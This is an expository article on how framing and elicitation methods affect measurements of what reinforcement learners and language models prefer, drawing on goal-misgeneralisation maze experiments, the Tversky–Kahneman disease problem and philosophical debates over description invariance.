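# Framing effects in measuring what learned agents prefer

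## What it means to ask a trained system what it prefers

Preference measurement in artificial intelligence is the attempt to find out which outcomes a trained system favours over others. These systems are learned agents, meaning that their way of choosing came from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Some are reinforcement learners, which improve by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Others are language models, which learn to continue text and are then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Neither kind comes with a readable list of its preferences, so a tester has to infer them from behaviour or from numbers inside the system. The result can change when the tester alters something that should not matter, such as the colour of a wall or the wording of a question.

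In this work, "prefer" has a weaker meaning than it does in conversation. An agent prefers A to B if it tends to pick A when it could have had either. Tagliabue and Dung (2025) use roughly this sense in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*. They grant that their experiments give no strong evidence that the models have preferences in more demanding senses, which may require consciousness or a particular internal structure.

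### A robot in a maze

A simulated robot from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates most of the vocabulary. The robot starts in an eight-by-eight maze containing a coloured shape, such as a red cross, and moves up, down, left or right on each turn. The maze and its contents are the environment, and the program that picks the moves is the agent. The agent gets no coordinates or description of the maze, only a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels on each turn. The sequence of pictures is its observation stream.

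The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent summarizes what it has received so far in an internal state z, and the policy π maps that state to an action, a = π(z). Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. In this maze, the robot gets +1 for reaching the cross, which ends the episode, and −0.1 for every other move, with a limit of 200 moves.

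A good policy has to look beyond the immediate reward, so *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes reward from value. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect to accumulate from there onwards. If the robot starts four moves from the cross and walks straight to it, it incurs three penalties and then collects the prize, for a total of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. From ten moves away, the total is 0.1. If it starts four moves away but wanders in circles until time runs out, it gets −20, so value depends on the policy as well as the state. Many methods also discount delayed rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is fifteen steps away counts for 0.86.

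Many reinforcement learners contain a network that predicts this sum from the current observation. This prediction, called the value estimate, is learned and can be badly wrong, particularly for observations unlike those in the network's training data.

### Two objects

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), experimenters trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places in a maze. After training, they gave it a maze with a yellow gem, which matched the original goal in colour, and a red diagonal line, which matched it in shape. In a follow-up, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent with the same training reliably went for the gem.

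That is a preference in the thin sense. A tester can record it by giving each option a number, called a utility, so that the higher number predicts the choice. Here u(gem) > u(red line), and any two numbers in that order will do. With more options, a single scale requires the choices to be transitive, as *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) explains. If the agent takes the gem over the line and the line over a blue ring, it must take the gem over the ring. Real agents also choose with some randomness, and a tester can use the gap between two utilities to represent how much more often the agent chooses one option than the other.

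Reward, value estimate and utility are all numbers assigned to situations, and people confuse them. The designer sets the reward. The value estimate is inside the agent. Utility is the tester's summary of what the agent chose, and the agent need not contain anything that corresponds to it. In the gem experiment, training had never rewarded the agent for a gem or a red line. The agent's choice between them was worth measuring because no one could have predicted it from the reward alone.

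### The tester's world and the agent's pictures

When a tester reports that the agent prefers gems to lines, the tester is describing a world with a gem in one corner and a line in another, but the agent received only pixels. *Reinforcement Learning* writes the relation as o = O(w, ε), where o is the observation, w is the state of the world, O is the process that turns that state into an observation, and ε is noise. Everything the agent does depends on o, which here is the pixels.

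A picture of a world omits some information about it. A picture of a door may match many places in a building, each of which calls for a different action. This is called perceptual aliasing. One world can also be pictured in many ways. The tester could draw the same maze with brick walls or plain ones, from above or from the robot's position, with a large gem or a small one. Somebody has to decide which picture will represent the world, and none is obviously neutral.

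In one check, the colour-and-shape experimenters put a yellow line in the maze along with an object the agent could not see. The agent stepped on the invisible object about 20 per cent of the time on its way to the line, so a simple count would suggest a modest preference for something it could not detect. The experimenters therefore treated 80 per cent, instead of 100, as the mark of a full preference. This corrects for accidental contact, but it leaves open whether the agent responded to the visible gem as a gem or as a patch of yellow.

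A language model's observations are text, and because the text is so readable, it is easy to forget that it is only a presentation of the model's environment. Tagliabue and Dung built a virtual environment of four rooms off a hallway. Each room held twenty letters on one theme: topics the model had earlier said it liked, coding problems, repetitive tasks, or criticism and belittling remarks. At first, the model saw only the opening 25 words of each letter in a room. It wrote a sentence or two on what the room seemed to be about, and the software showed it that note at every later decision. Tagliabue and Dung shuffled the themes among the rooms from session to session so that a preference for Room 2 would not be mistaken for a preference for coding problems. Shuffling does not control for the wording of the previews, however, and a different 25 words from each letter might have given the model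 a different impression of the room.

### The disease problem

Psychologists ran into the same difficulty with people. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between these programmes:

- Program A: "200 people will be saved."
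- Program B: a one-third probability that 600 people will be saved, and a two-thirds probability that nobody will.

Here 72 per cent chose A, the sure option. A separate group of 155 read the same story with different endings:

- Program C: "400 people will die."
- Program D: a one-third probability that nobody will die, and a two-thirds probability that 600 people will.

This time only 22 per cent chose the sure option. Yet A and C describe the same result, since 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths, and B and D describe the same gamble. The change in wording lowered the share who chose the sure option by 50 percentage points.

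A framing effect is a change in choice or evaluation caused by presenting the same option differently. Tversky and Kahneman compared it to looking at two mountains from different places. The nearer one may look taller, but a competent observer does not conclude that the mountains have changed height. They used "frame" to mean the decision-maker's conception of the problem, which depends partly on the wording and partly on the person's norms and habits. For learned agents, it is more practical to use "frame" to mean the presentation, because the tester controls the presentation and can seldom inspect the agent's conception.

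The effect has replicated, but at a smaller size. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports that when 36 teams reran the experiment, the estimated effect was 53 to 67 per cent of the original. Gaines ran his own version with 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020, replacing the imaginary disease with pandemic policy. The framing shifted the share choosing the sure option by about 5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Most other replications from that year found an effect at least as large as the 36 teams had.

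A more awkward objection is that the two wordings may not be equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves the other 400 unmentioned, and a reader might take it to mean at least 200. Joe and Leif (2013), in *Exactly*, tested a criticism of this kind by David Mandel and found the effect robust to precise wording. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, a later experiment with 1,697 participants, found that mismatched descriptions accounted for some of the effect, but some of it remained among the 477 people who chose between fully described options. So the classic experiment probably mixed a difference in content with a true framing effect. Anyone who compares two presentations for a machine runs the same risk. Fisher also raises the question of whether the chooser recognises the two descriptions as equivalent, which is one reason formal tests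 of sameness matter. These results come from people, so whether language models respond to gain and loss wording in the same way has to be tested separately.

### Same option, different question

In the disease problem, everyone picks one of two programmes, and only the wording changes. A tester can also keep the wording and change the method of eliciting the preference. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* uses the term description invariance for the requirement that a preference not depend on how the options are described, and procedure invariance for the requirement that it not depend on how it is elicited.

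His main evidence against procedure invariance in people includes an experiment in a Las Vegas casino. Players considered two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each. The safer bet gave an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24. The long shot gave a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5. On average, each bet is worth 9 chips. When asked to choose, players picked each bet about equally often. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88 per cent of the time. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 per cent priced the long shot above it. Players seem to pay more attention to the probabilities when choosing and to the amounts when pricing.

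Economists tried for years to eliminate preference reversals and failed. Slovic reports that the reversals did eventually disappear in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but he still concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering rather than report ones they already had. *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 2012) makes the related point that theories of choice treat preference as a primitive, which acquires empirical meaning only through some procedure such as choosing or pricing. If some learned agent also constructs its preferences this way, a tester whose two methods disagree should not assume that one of them must be correct.

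Grüne-Yanoff (2016) notes in *Framing* that some philosophers count the method of elicitation as a further kind of framing. Keeping framing and elicitation method separate is more useful because the remedies differ. The tester re-examines the observations when description invariance fails, and the method when procedure invariance fails.

Language models show a result much like the casino one. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 values, including truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models, once from abstract comparisons and once from 3,000 concrete dilemmas. It then measured how well the two rankings agreed, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation. Agreement for one large model, LLaMA-3.1-405B-Instruct, was about 0.2 when every question forced a choice. It was about 0.7 when the abstract comparisons also allowed the answers "Equal Preference"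 and "Depends". When the dilemmas allowed them too, agreement for many models fell to zero or below.

The last figure may be low more because data were scarce than because the models' preferences changed. Mahajan and colleagues discarded neutral answers before building the rankings, and many models gave few other answers. One could also object that a question with four answers is not equivalent to a question with two. Still, readers who saw only one of these figures would reach quite different conclusions about whether the model acts on the values it states, depending on which figure they saw.

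### Choices, scores and words

Elicitation is any procedure that produces evidence of preferences. Researchers can elicit a learned agent's preferences in three main ways.

- **Watch choices.** The tester offers options and counts what the agent takes, as with the gem and the red line.
- **Read an internal score.** The tester takes a number from inside the system, such as a value estimate, and compares it across options.
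- **Ask in words.** The tester puts the question to a language model and records the answer.

An instrument is a complete procedure of any of these kinds, including its format, response scale and scoring. Instruments are less independent of one another than the list suggests. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) had models choose between pairs of tasks and fitted a utility to each task. It then trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, to predict those utilities. Because the utilities came from the model's choices, some agreement between the probe's scores and those choices is built in. The paper also reports two more telling tests, which examine whether the scores predict choices among new tasks and whether pushing the activations along the probe's direction changes what the model picks. According to Tagliabue and Dung,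 asking a model in words assumes that it has preferences it can introspect, understands the question, and is disposed to answer accurately.

### Who needs the answer

Some people want these measurements in order to check what goal training produced. In training, the maze agent's target was always a yellow line, so even perfect performance could not show whether the agent had learned to seek yellow things or lines. If the designer wanted it to seek lines, it had learned the wrong goal, and only a test that separated colour from shape could reveal this. This failure is usually called goal misgeneralisation.

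Other researchers ask what a model prefers in order to assess its values. Mahajan and colleagues argue that as language models act more independently, their risks depend increasingly on their propensities as well as their capabilities. They took the 16 values in their study from documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI set out how their models should behave. Such documents endorse both honesty and helpfulness, and an assessor wants to know which one the model favors when they conflict.

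Researchers on AI welfare ask for a different reason. Many theories of welfare link how well a life goes to the satisfaction of preferences, so if some AI systems can fare well or badly, their preferences may be evidence of how they are faring. Tagliabue and Dung leave open whether current models are such systems. They found reliable correlations between what some models said they liked and where those models spent their time, but answers to a wellbeing questionnaire generally changed when the prompt changed in ways that kept its meaning. Anthropic (2026) also covered model welfare in the pre-release assessment of its model Claude Opus 4.6.

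These groups can tolerate framing effects to different degrees. An engineer whose robot will only ever work in one kind of maze, seen through one camera, may be content with a preference that holds only for those images. A welfare researcher can hardly accept that, because it would be strange if what is good for a system depended on how somebody phrased the prompt.

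## Deciding whether two presentations show the same option

In the disease problem, subtraction is enough to show that the two wordings describe the same programme. No similar calculation exists when a robot sees a room as pixels, so the tester needs a model of what the agent could know from each picture and how it uses that knowledge.

### A simple model

Let w be a world, such as a room with fruit in it. A presentation f turns the world into observations f(w), which the agent evaluates as V(f(w)). V can be any number the tester obtains from the agent, such as a value estimate or a utility fitted to choices. This is the earlier relation o = O(w, ε) with the noise omitted and f as the presentation the tester chose. A second presentation g yields V(g(w)), and the tester has to interpret any difference between V(f(w)) and V(g(w)).

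An agent that is unsure which world it is in can weigh the possibilities:

V(o) = Σ P(w′ | o) × U(w′)

Here P(w′ | o) is the probability the agent gives to world w′ after observing o, and U(w′) is what that world is worth to it. A learned agent need not compute anything like this. The formula is useful because it keeps what the agent believes apart from what it wants. If U is the same under both presentations, subtraction gives

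V(f(w)) − V(g(w)) = Σ [P(w′ | f(w)) − P(w′ | g(w))] × U(w′)

so the whole gap comes from beliefs.

An agent may have good reason to form different beliefs from two pictures of the same option. By Bayes' rule, a perfect reasoner who sees o gives each world w′ a probability proportional to P(w′) × P(o | w′), the prior probability of that world times the probability of seeing o in it. Two pictures carry the same information only if the ratio of P(f(w) | w′) to P(g(w) | w′) is the same for every world w′ that might be the real one. If a picture of an open door turns up mostly in worlds with fruit and a picture of a closed door turns up in all worlds, the ratio varies and the agent should form different beliefs. If the ratio is constant and the agent's beliefs still differ, it has failed to recognise the option in at least one of the pictures. The agent may also believe the room is the same both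 times and still value it differently, in which case U itself depends on the presentation.

These causes can add up within one gap. Write P* for the perfect reasoner's probabilities, P for the agent's, and a subscript for the presentation. The gap is then exactly the sum of three terms:

- information: Σ (P*_f − P*_g) × U_f
- recognition: Σ [(P_f − P*_f) − (P_g − P*_g)] × U_f
- evaluation: Σ P_g × (U_f − U_g)

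A tester could make the split equally well with U_g in the first two lines and P_f in the last. When an agent both misreads a picture and revalues what it sees, the two versions give different shares to each cause. P* also requires a starting point, and for a learned agent the natural one is how often things occurred in its training.

### The room with the fruit

Suppose an agent values a room with fruit at 10 and an empty room at 0. The tester shows the agent one room, which contains fruit, in three ways.

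| What the agent sees | Evaluation | Likely cause of the gap | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit in its usual colour | 10 | – | – |
| A closed door | 3 | The picture carries less information | Show the fruit, then close the door |
| Fruit in another colour | 4 | The evaluation depends on the presentation | Test recognition, and check what colour meant in training |

When the door is closed, the agent believes there is fruit in the room with probability 0.3, so it should value the option at 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3. The gap of 7 between this and the value of 10 when the fruit is visible is not a framing effect, because the room is the same but the agent knows it is getting fruit in one case and only a 30 per cent chance of fruit in the other. An agent that valued the closed door at 10 would be making a mistake. If the agent has a memory, the tester can let it see the fruit before the door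 shuts, and its evaluation should then rise to 10.

The cause of the gap depends on whether 0.3 was a reasonable belief. If fruit lay behind 30 per cent of such doors in training, missing information explains the whole gap. If it lay behind 80 per cent of them, an evaluation based on that frequency would have been 8, so missing information accounts for 2 of the 7 points and bad inference for the other 5.

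The recoloured fruit is a harder case, because a value of 4 has two possible explanations. The agent may be 40 per cent sure it sees fruit and value fruit at 10, or it may be certain it sees fruit and value fruit of this colour at 4. To tell these apart, the tester needs a task that depends on recognising fruit but not on liking it. The tester could train the agent to turn left when a picture contains fruit and right when it does not, with the same reward for either correct turn, and then show it fruit in the new colour. In the example, the agent passes such a test, so failure to recognise the fruit is no longer a good explanation.

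Passing the test shows that the system can tell fruit from other things, but the part of the network that produces the evaluation may not use that ability. For example, a maze agent that pursues yellow things might be able to distinguish a line from a gem but ignore the difference when it chooses.

Colour may also have carried information. If blue fruit was often rotten in training, blue is a sign of a worse world, and 4 may be a good estimate. The easiest check is to look in the training record for how much reward followed fruit of each colour. If the agent never met blue fruit, the tester can instead let a copy of the agent eat it until the copy has had every chance to learn its value, and then measure again. If a gap remains, that is good evidence that the evaluation depends on the presentation. The result is harder to interpret if the gap closes, because the extra training may have corrected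 a belief or changed what the agent wants.

### Snapshots, histories and order

So far f(w) has been a single picture, but most agents receive a stream of pictures, and many carry a summary of it forward. An agent that watched the door close on the fruit and an agent that has just arrived see the same final picture, but they should evaluate it differently. For an agent with memory, a tester should therefore compare the whole history up to the moment of evaluation. A tester who compares only the last pictures may mistake a difference in evidence for a framing effect, or may miss a framing effect because the earlier pictures cancelled it.

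The order of the pictures can be evidence too. If the agent sees fruit in a room and later sees the same room empty, the fruit has gone, whereas the reverse order means that fruit has arrived, so we shouldn't expect the same evaluation in both cases. But if nothing changes between observations, and each observation depends only on the world, the perfect reasoner's belief is proportional to P(w′) × P(o₁ | w′) × P(o₂ | w′), which doesn't change when o₁ and o₂ are swapped. Under these conditions, an agent that ranks a room with fruit and a room with nuts by which it saw first is showing an order effect that the evidence cannot justify. It may have forgotten the earlier room, which counts as a failure of recognition, or it may give extra weight to whatever it saw last. Showing both orders reveals the effect, and a memory test helps explain it.

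### Fruit, or the sight of fruit

The model assigns utilities to worlds. Someone could object that a reinforcement learner has never dealt with worlds and instead values a certain kind of picture. On that view, the blue fruit is a different option, and the drop from 10 to 4 reflects a preference about pictures.

The usual formalism encourages this reading. Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* starts from the observation that in classical reinforcement learning, the agent either perceives its reward on every turn or can compute it from the history so far. But we can easily imagine agents that care about things they never perceive. If Alice, who lives in Dominica, donates to prevent malaria in Africa, she will probably never see the person she saved.

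One could try to reduce this case to the ordinary one by treating Alice's reward as her expectation of the good she has done, given what she has observed. This leaves expected utility the same but changes regret, the expected shortfall compared with an agent that knew the true environment from the start, because even that agent must now calculate its reward as if it did not know the environment.

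Letting rewards depend without restriction on things the agent doesn't observe causes another problem. Kosoy describes an environment with two possible versions, where the best policy is always to take one action in the first version and always to take a different action in the second. Nothing the agent can do will produce evidence about which version it is in, so no agent could learn to do well there. Kosoy's remedy is to attach rewards to "instrumental states", which are defined by their observable consequences. Two states are the same if every course of action would lead to the same probabilities of observations from both. For every reward function of this kind that meets certain mathematical conditions, the agent could run an experiment that gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment the experiment began.

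The experiment may disrupt the agent's task. In Kosoy's illustration, an agent pulls levers to shape scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look, but doing so jolts the machinery and ruins the work. An agent that wants paperclips should therefore keep the shutter closed most of the time, while one that wants to see paperclips has to open it. In another illustration, rewards are hidden even though everything is visible. A robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight, and it can tell the two metals apart by sight but doesn't know which is heavier until it tries.

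By this standard, two situations are the same option if nothing the agent could ever do would distinguish them. This doesn't settle whether the blue fruit and the red fruit are the same option, because anyone can tell them apart by looking. Whether a detectable difference should affect an option's value depends on the reward function.

Kosoy also gives a reason not to let utilities depend on the whole history. For any policy, it is easy to construct a history-dependent reward that makes that policy optimal. A tester who can say that the agent valued a particular sequence of pictures can explain away every framing effect, so the measurement no longer rules anything out. The claim that an agent values observations therefore needs separate evidence.

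One source of evidence is what the agent tries to affect. On this account, something is an agent's goal to the extent that the agent picks its actions for their effect on that thing. A badly lit picture of fruit may change what the agent does because it distorts the agent's information about the fruit, even if the agent doesn't care about lighting. To test this, the tester could offer two levers and require the agent to give up something small to pull either one. The first lever hangs a picture of fruit in front of the agent's camera, whatever the room contains. The second puts fruit in the room while the door stays shut, so the agent can't see it. Pulling the first lever suggests that the agent wants the sight of fruit, and pulling the second suggests that it wants the fruit itself. The test works only if the agent understands what the levers do. In most training environments the fruit and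 the sight of it arrive together, so an agent may ignore the second lever merely because it never learned that there can be fruit behind a closed door.

Abram Demski objects to the term U(w′), which assigns a number to each complete world. Taken literally, this requires a utility for every arrangement of particles, and an agent would have to rebuild its preferences each time physics improved. He proposes assigning utilities to events instead, using a framework developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. The events "there is fruit in this room" and "this room is empty" each have a desirability. If the two events exclude each other and cover every case, the desirability of the closed door is their average weighted by probability, which gives 3 as before without using utilities for complete worlds.

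This suits measurement well, since no tester can offer an agent a choice between complete worlds. Critics answer that a utility function can also be defined over ordinary objects such as fruit and people, leaving microscopic physics to the agent's model of how those objects behave. They add that Demski's proposal is incomplete without an account of the language in which events are described. That objection matters here because the tester cannot determine from the framework which language the agent uses. If the language has only "fruit", the blue and red fruit are one event, and an agent that values them differently is inconsistent. If it also has "blue fruit", they are two events, and the agent can value them differently without inconsistency.

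### When the formalism changes

Researchers also choose how to write down the loop between agent and environment, and they usually assume that the choice makes no difference. In *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander and Pedersen ask when that assumption holds. To move from an old framework to a new one, they require a way to convert old agents into new ones and new environments into old ones. The conversions must preserve comparisons, so that one converted agent does worse than another in a new environment exactly when the original agent did worse in the corresponding old one. If one framework allows all whole-number rewards and another allows only even ones, doubling and halving the rewards gives such conversions in both directions.

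They then take four frameworks that differ only in whether agents, and whether environments, may behave randomly. Of the twelve possible conversions between them, five exist, and no two frameworks convert both ways. The proof relies on mixing environments. If environments can be random, a weighted coin toss can choose between a bad environment and a better one, and varying the weight gives an endless rising series of expected total rewards that stays below some other total. If nothing is random and rewards are whole numbers, the totals are also whole numbers, so an endless rising series of them eventually exceeds any given total.

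The result depends on whole-number rewards. Alexander and Pedersen do not know whether it holds for fractions, and another standard of equivalence might be easier to meet. The result also concerns how well agents perform, not what they prefer. Even so, a tester who replaces an agent's random choices with its most probable action to get cleaner data should not assume that the simplified agent has the same preferences.

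### Whether framing effects are irrational

If the agent's answers still differ between the two presentations after the controls are in place, many would call it irrational, and some testers would discard its answers for that reason. This judgment relies on description invariance, also called extensionality, the principle that preferences should not depend on how the options are described. Tversky and Kahneman argued in 1986 that no single theory can both describe and prescribe choice, because the principle is plainly correct and people reliably violate it.

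The argument is that if two presentations leave an agent with the same beliefs and wants, and it picks A under one and B under the other, then it picked the worse option at least once. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) reply in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that this argument needs two premises that often fail: that the wording carries no relevant information, and that the agent's preferences rank every pair of options.

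#### What a choice of words gives away

Two logically equivalent descriptions can still give a listener different information, because the speaker had some reason to pick one of them. A cup with water to the halfway line is both half full and half empty, but speakers tend to say "half empty" when the cup used to be full. Suppose they say it 60 per cent of the time about a cup that was full before and 20 per cent of the time about one that was empty, and otherwise say "half full". A listener who starts with even odds should conclude from "half empty" that the cup was full before with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. From "half full", the probability is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or one third. In the model, P(o | w′) includes the speaker's habits, so the two phrases fail the test for equal information.

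Sher and McKenzie showed in 2006 that people pick up on this without being told to. Each participant poured water from a full cup into an empty one so that both held the same amount, and then had to place "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" on the edge of the table. When asked for the half-empty cup, people were more likely to choose the one that had been full.

Wording can also reveal the speaker's opinion. In an earlier study, people playing research supervisors gave more money to a team when told that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when told that 20 of the 50 had failed. Sher and McKenzie described a team to participants as either very strong or very weak and asked them to report its record to a manager. Participants were more likely to report the number of successes when the team was strong, so a listener who hears about successes has some reason to think well of the team.

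None of this proves that such inferences cause framing effects. As evidence that they do, McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Leong and others about a basketball player who "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. One group rated the player, and rated him higher in the "made" version. A second group estimated how well a typical player shoots, and guessed lower after reading "made". A third group read both percentages together, so neither wording was favoured, along with an estimate from someone in the second group. Their ratings showed the same kind of gap. In a further experiment, the effect was much smaller among people who knew basketball and so had less need to guess what was typical. They were not simply harder to sway, since they were as susceptible as anyone to framing in a medical example.

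Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychology of Framing*, go further and treat framing as an unavoidable part of communication, since every message has to take some form. They regard its effects as "a sensible response to messages that communicate different information". That is persuasive for cups and basketball players, but too generous to framing effects in general. A listener can draw the right kind of inference and still take it too far, for example by becoming certain when "half empty" justifies a probability of only 0.75. The explanation also doesn't yet cover the disease problem, as McKenzie and colleagues concede. There, both programmes are described in terms of lives saved or both in terms of deaths, and nobody has shown why that choice of wording should be evidence for one programme over the other.

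How much of this applies to learned agents depends on their training. A maze agent has no speaker whose word choice it could interpret, although its designers may have unintentionally linked colour to quality. A language model is trained on text by people who choose their words for reasons, so it may well have learned the same regularities. Randomising the wording across trials makes it uninformative, but the model has no way to detect this. The basketball experiment suggests a better control, which is to state explicitly whatever the wording might imply, such as the usual success rate, and measure how much of the gap remains.

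#### Options without a ranking

McKenzie and colleagues also object to completeness, the assumption that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If someone is indifferent between a and b, they must prefer a slightly better version of a to b. Someone who lacks a preference between a and b may still lack one after a is slightly improved. For example, a person might value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact amount at which they would switch from preferring the hat to preferring the money.

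In their example, an agent cares about the first of two attributes between two and three times as much as the second. An option scoring (5, 5) beats one scoring (4, 6) at any weight in that range, but it beats one scoring (4, 7.5) only if the weight is above 2.5. The agent's values do not settle the second comparison, so if one presentation leads it to choose (5, 5) and another leads it to choose (4, 7.5), neither choice is wrong.

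This defence works well for a single choice but less well for a series. McKenzie and colleagues accept that two choices that are harmless separately can combine badly. Kahneman and Tversky had people make one choice about gains and another about losses, and the popular pair of answers added up to a slightly worse gamble than the opposite pair would have given. The defence also fits some learned agents better than others. A network that outputs one number for every observation ranks every pair of observations, so if it outputs 10 for red fruit and 4 for blue, a tester cannot easily say that it has no preference between them. A language model that may answer "Depends", as in Mahajan and colleagues' experiments, could leave some pairs unranked.

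#### Asking the people who show the effect

Given the arguments over whether two wordings are equivalent, Kahneman came to think that the decision-maker should judge whether the difference justifies different choices. He and Tversky reported, without giving figures, that people who saw their conflicting answers wanted to be consistent. In 1993, Deborah Frisch reported that among people who showed the framing effect in the disease problem, 69 per cent in one experiment and 47 per cent in another said the two versions deserved the same answer.

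McKenzie and colleagues described ground beef to the same people as "85% lean" and as "15% fat", and 45 per cent rated the two differently. When participants saw the descriptions side by side and were told that only the wording differed, 15 per cent changed a rating. On an 11-point scale of how reasonable it is to respond differently, those who had shown the framing effect averaged 6.4 and the rest 3.3. Hardly anyone moved towards responding the same way to both descriptions after reading an argument for each side, though the researchers warn that differently worded arguments might have persuaded more people.

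So people disown their framing effects less readily than originally claimed. The criterion is also hard to apply to machines. No one can ask a maze agent what it thinks of its choices. A language model will give an opinion, but only in response to another prompt, and the opinion may change with that prompt's wording.

#### Framing as the order of thought

In *Framing as Path Dependence*, Gold and List (2004) attribute framing effects to what the agent was disposed to accept before any framing. In their model, an agent considers propositions one at a time and judges each by its initial disposition, unless its earlier commitments already settle the matter, in which case it follows them. An agent disposed to accept P, "if P then Q", and not-Q will be committed to Q if it considers them in that order, but will accept not-Q if it considers not-Q first.

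They apply this to the disease problem by giving the agent two principles. The first, which favours the sure programme, is that it is not worth risking that nobody is saved when another programme saves some people for certain. The second, which favours the gamble, is that it is unacceptable to condemn some people to certain death when another programme offers a chance that nobody dies. If talk of saving lives makes the agent consider the first principle first, it chooses the sure programme and stops deliberating. Talk of deaths leads it to choose the gamble instead.

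Gold and List prove that the order in which an agent considers propositions can reverse its decision if and only if its dispositions are implicitly inconsistent, meaning that one consistent set of them entails the decision and another entails its opposite. A framing effect also requires that the two presentations lead the agent through the propositions in those different orders. This is an empirical claim, and Gold and List say it needs more research.

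The theorem is sound, but it depends heavily on the principles having no exceptions. Someone who believes that certain rescue is usually better and that certain death is usually worse can weigh the two considerations without contradiction. It is also unclear whether a network accepts propositions one by one. The model is easiest to test on a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A tester could dictate which consideration the language model takes up first and see whether its choice follows that consideration, although the written reasoning may not be what produces the choice.

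#### Valuing one outcome in two ways, knowingly

Bermúdez (2022), in *Against extensionality*, defends framing effects that survive full knowledge. His leading case is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia or abandon the expedition to Troy. Agamemnon prefers following the will of the goddess Artemis to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical because they would form a cycle if the two descriptions were interchangeable. He holds, however, that people prefer outcomes only under a description. Each description highlights some reasons and hides others, so a person who wants to do justice to a complicated situation may need both.

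Another application is self-control. Someone tempted by a drink may rank the drink above a clear head in the morning, but rank "having resisted" above the drink. Bermúdez cites a study by Mischel and Baker in which children waited for a larger treat. Children encouraged to think of marshmallows as puffy clouds and pretzels as little brown logs waited 13 minutes on average, compared with 5 minutes for those encouraged to think of them as chewy or crunchy.

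The argument is convincing about deliberation, because a person who can see a problem in only one way will overlook reasons. It is less convincing about choice, because Agamemnon still has to sacrifice his daughter or not, and he cannot decide which from his two rankings. In the self-control case, it is doubtful that the outcome is the same under both descriptions. Bermúdez himself suggests that having resisted may be a sign of how one will behave in future, which is information. And as with utilities on histories, if every description creates a new object of preference, no pattern of choices could show that anyone is inconsistent.

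Bermúdez defends only some framing effects. He distinguishes them from the classic experiments, where he thinks people usually fail to notice that the two options are equivalent. A similar defence of a learned agent would need evidence that the agent recognises the option under both presentations, which a recognition test can supply. It would also need to identify a reason that each presentation brings to the agent's attention. Agamemnon's reasons are duty and fatherhood, but it is hard to think of such reasons for an agent that drops its evaluation from 10 to 4 when the fruit turns blue.

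## Testing a reinforcement learner by offering it two objects

The simplest way to find out what a maze agent prefers is to put two objects in a maze and see which one it reaches. The agent needs no language, and the tester needs no access to the inside of the network. But an agent can reach one object first for reasons that have little to do with preferring it, so most of the procedure consists of controls:

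1. Train the agent to reach one goal, such as a yellow line, until it does so reliably.
2. Place two other objects at random positions in mazes the agent has never seen.
3. Run many episodes and record whether the agent reaches the first object, the second or neither.
4. Measure separately whether the agent still finds its way around competently.
5. Estimate how often it touches an object by accident.
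6. Train more agents in the same way with different random seeds, and test those too.
7. With results for many pairs, give each object a score that fits some of the pairs, and check whether the scores predict the rest.

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. Here the seed determines the network's initial weights and which mazes the agent trains in, so two agents with different seeds get the same kind of training but different experiences.

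### The yellow gem and the red line

Langosco and colleagues ran an early version of the test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow line, seemed to prefer colour over shape. It chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. Both objects were placed at random, so the result could not be explained by the agent favouring one corner of the maze.

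Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek tried to reproduce this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* and noticed problems with the images. The software draws the maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. When an object was still visible, it covered one to four coloured pixels. The gem and the yellow line were also slightly different shades of yellow, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

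This weakens the original result but does not overturn it. If the two kinds of erasure were independent, the agent saw both objects in about 40 per cent of levels, only the gem in another 40, only the line in 10, and neither in 10. An agent with no preference that went to whatever it could see would reach the gem first about 65 per cent of the time. The observed 89 per cent is well above that, but the shrinking could still account for much of the apparent preference.

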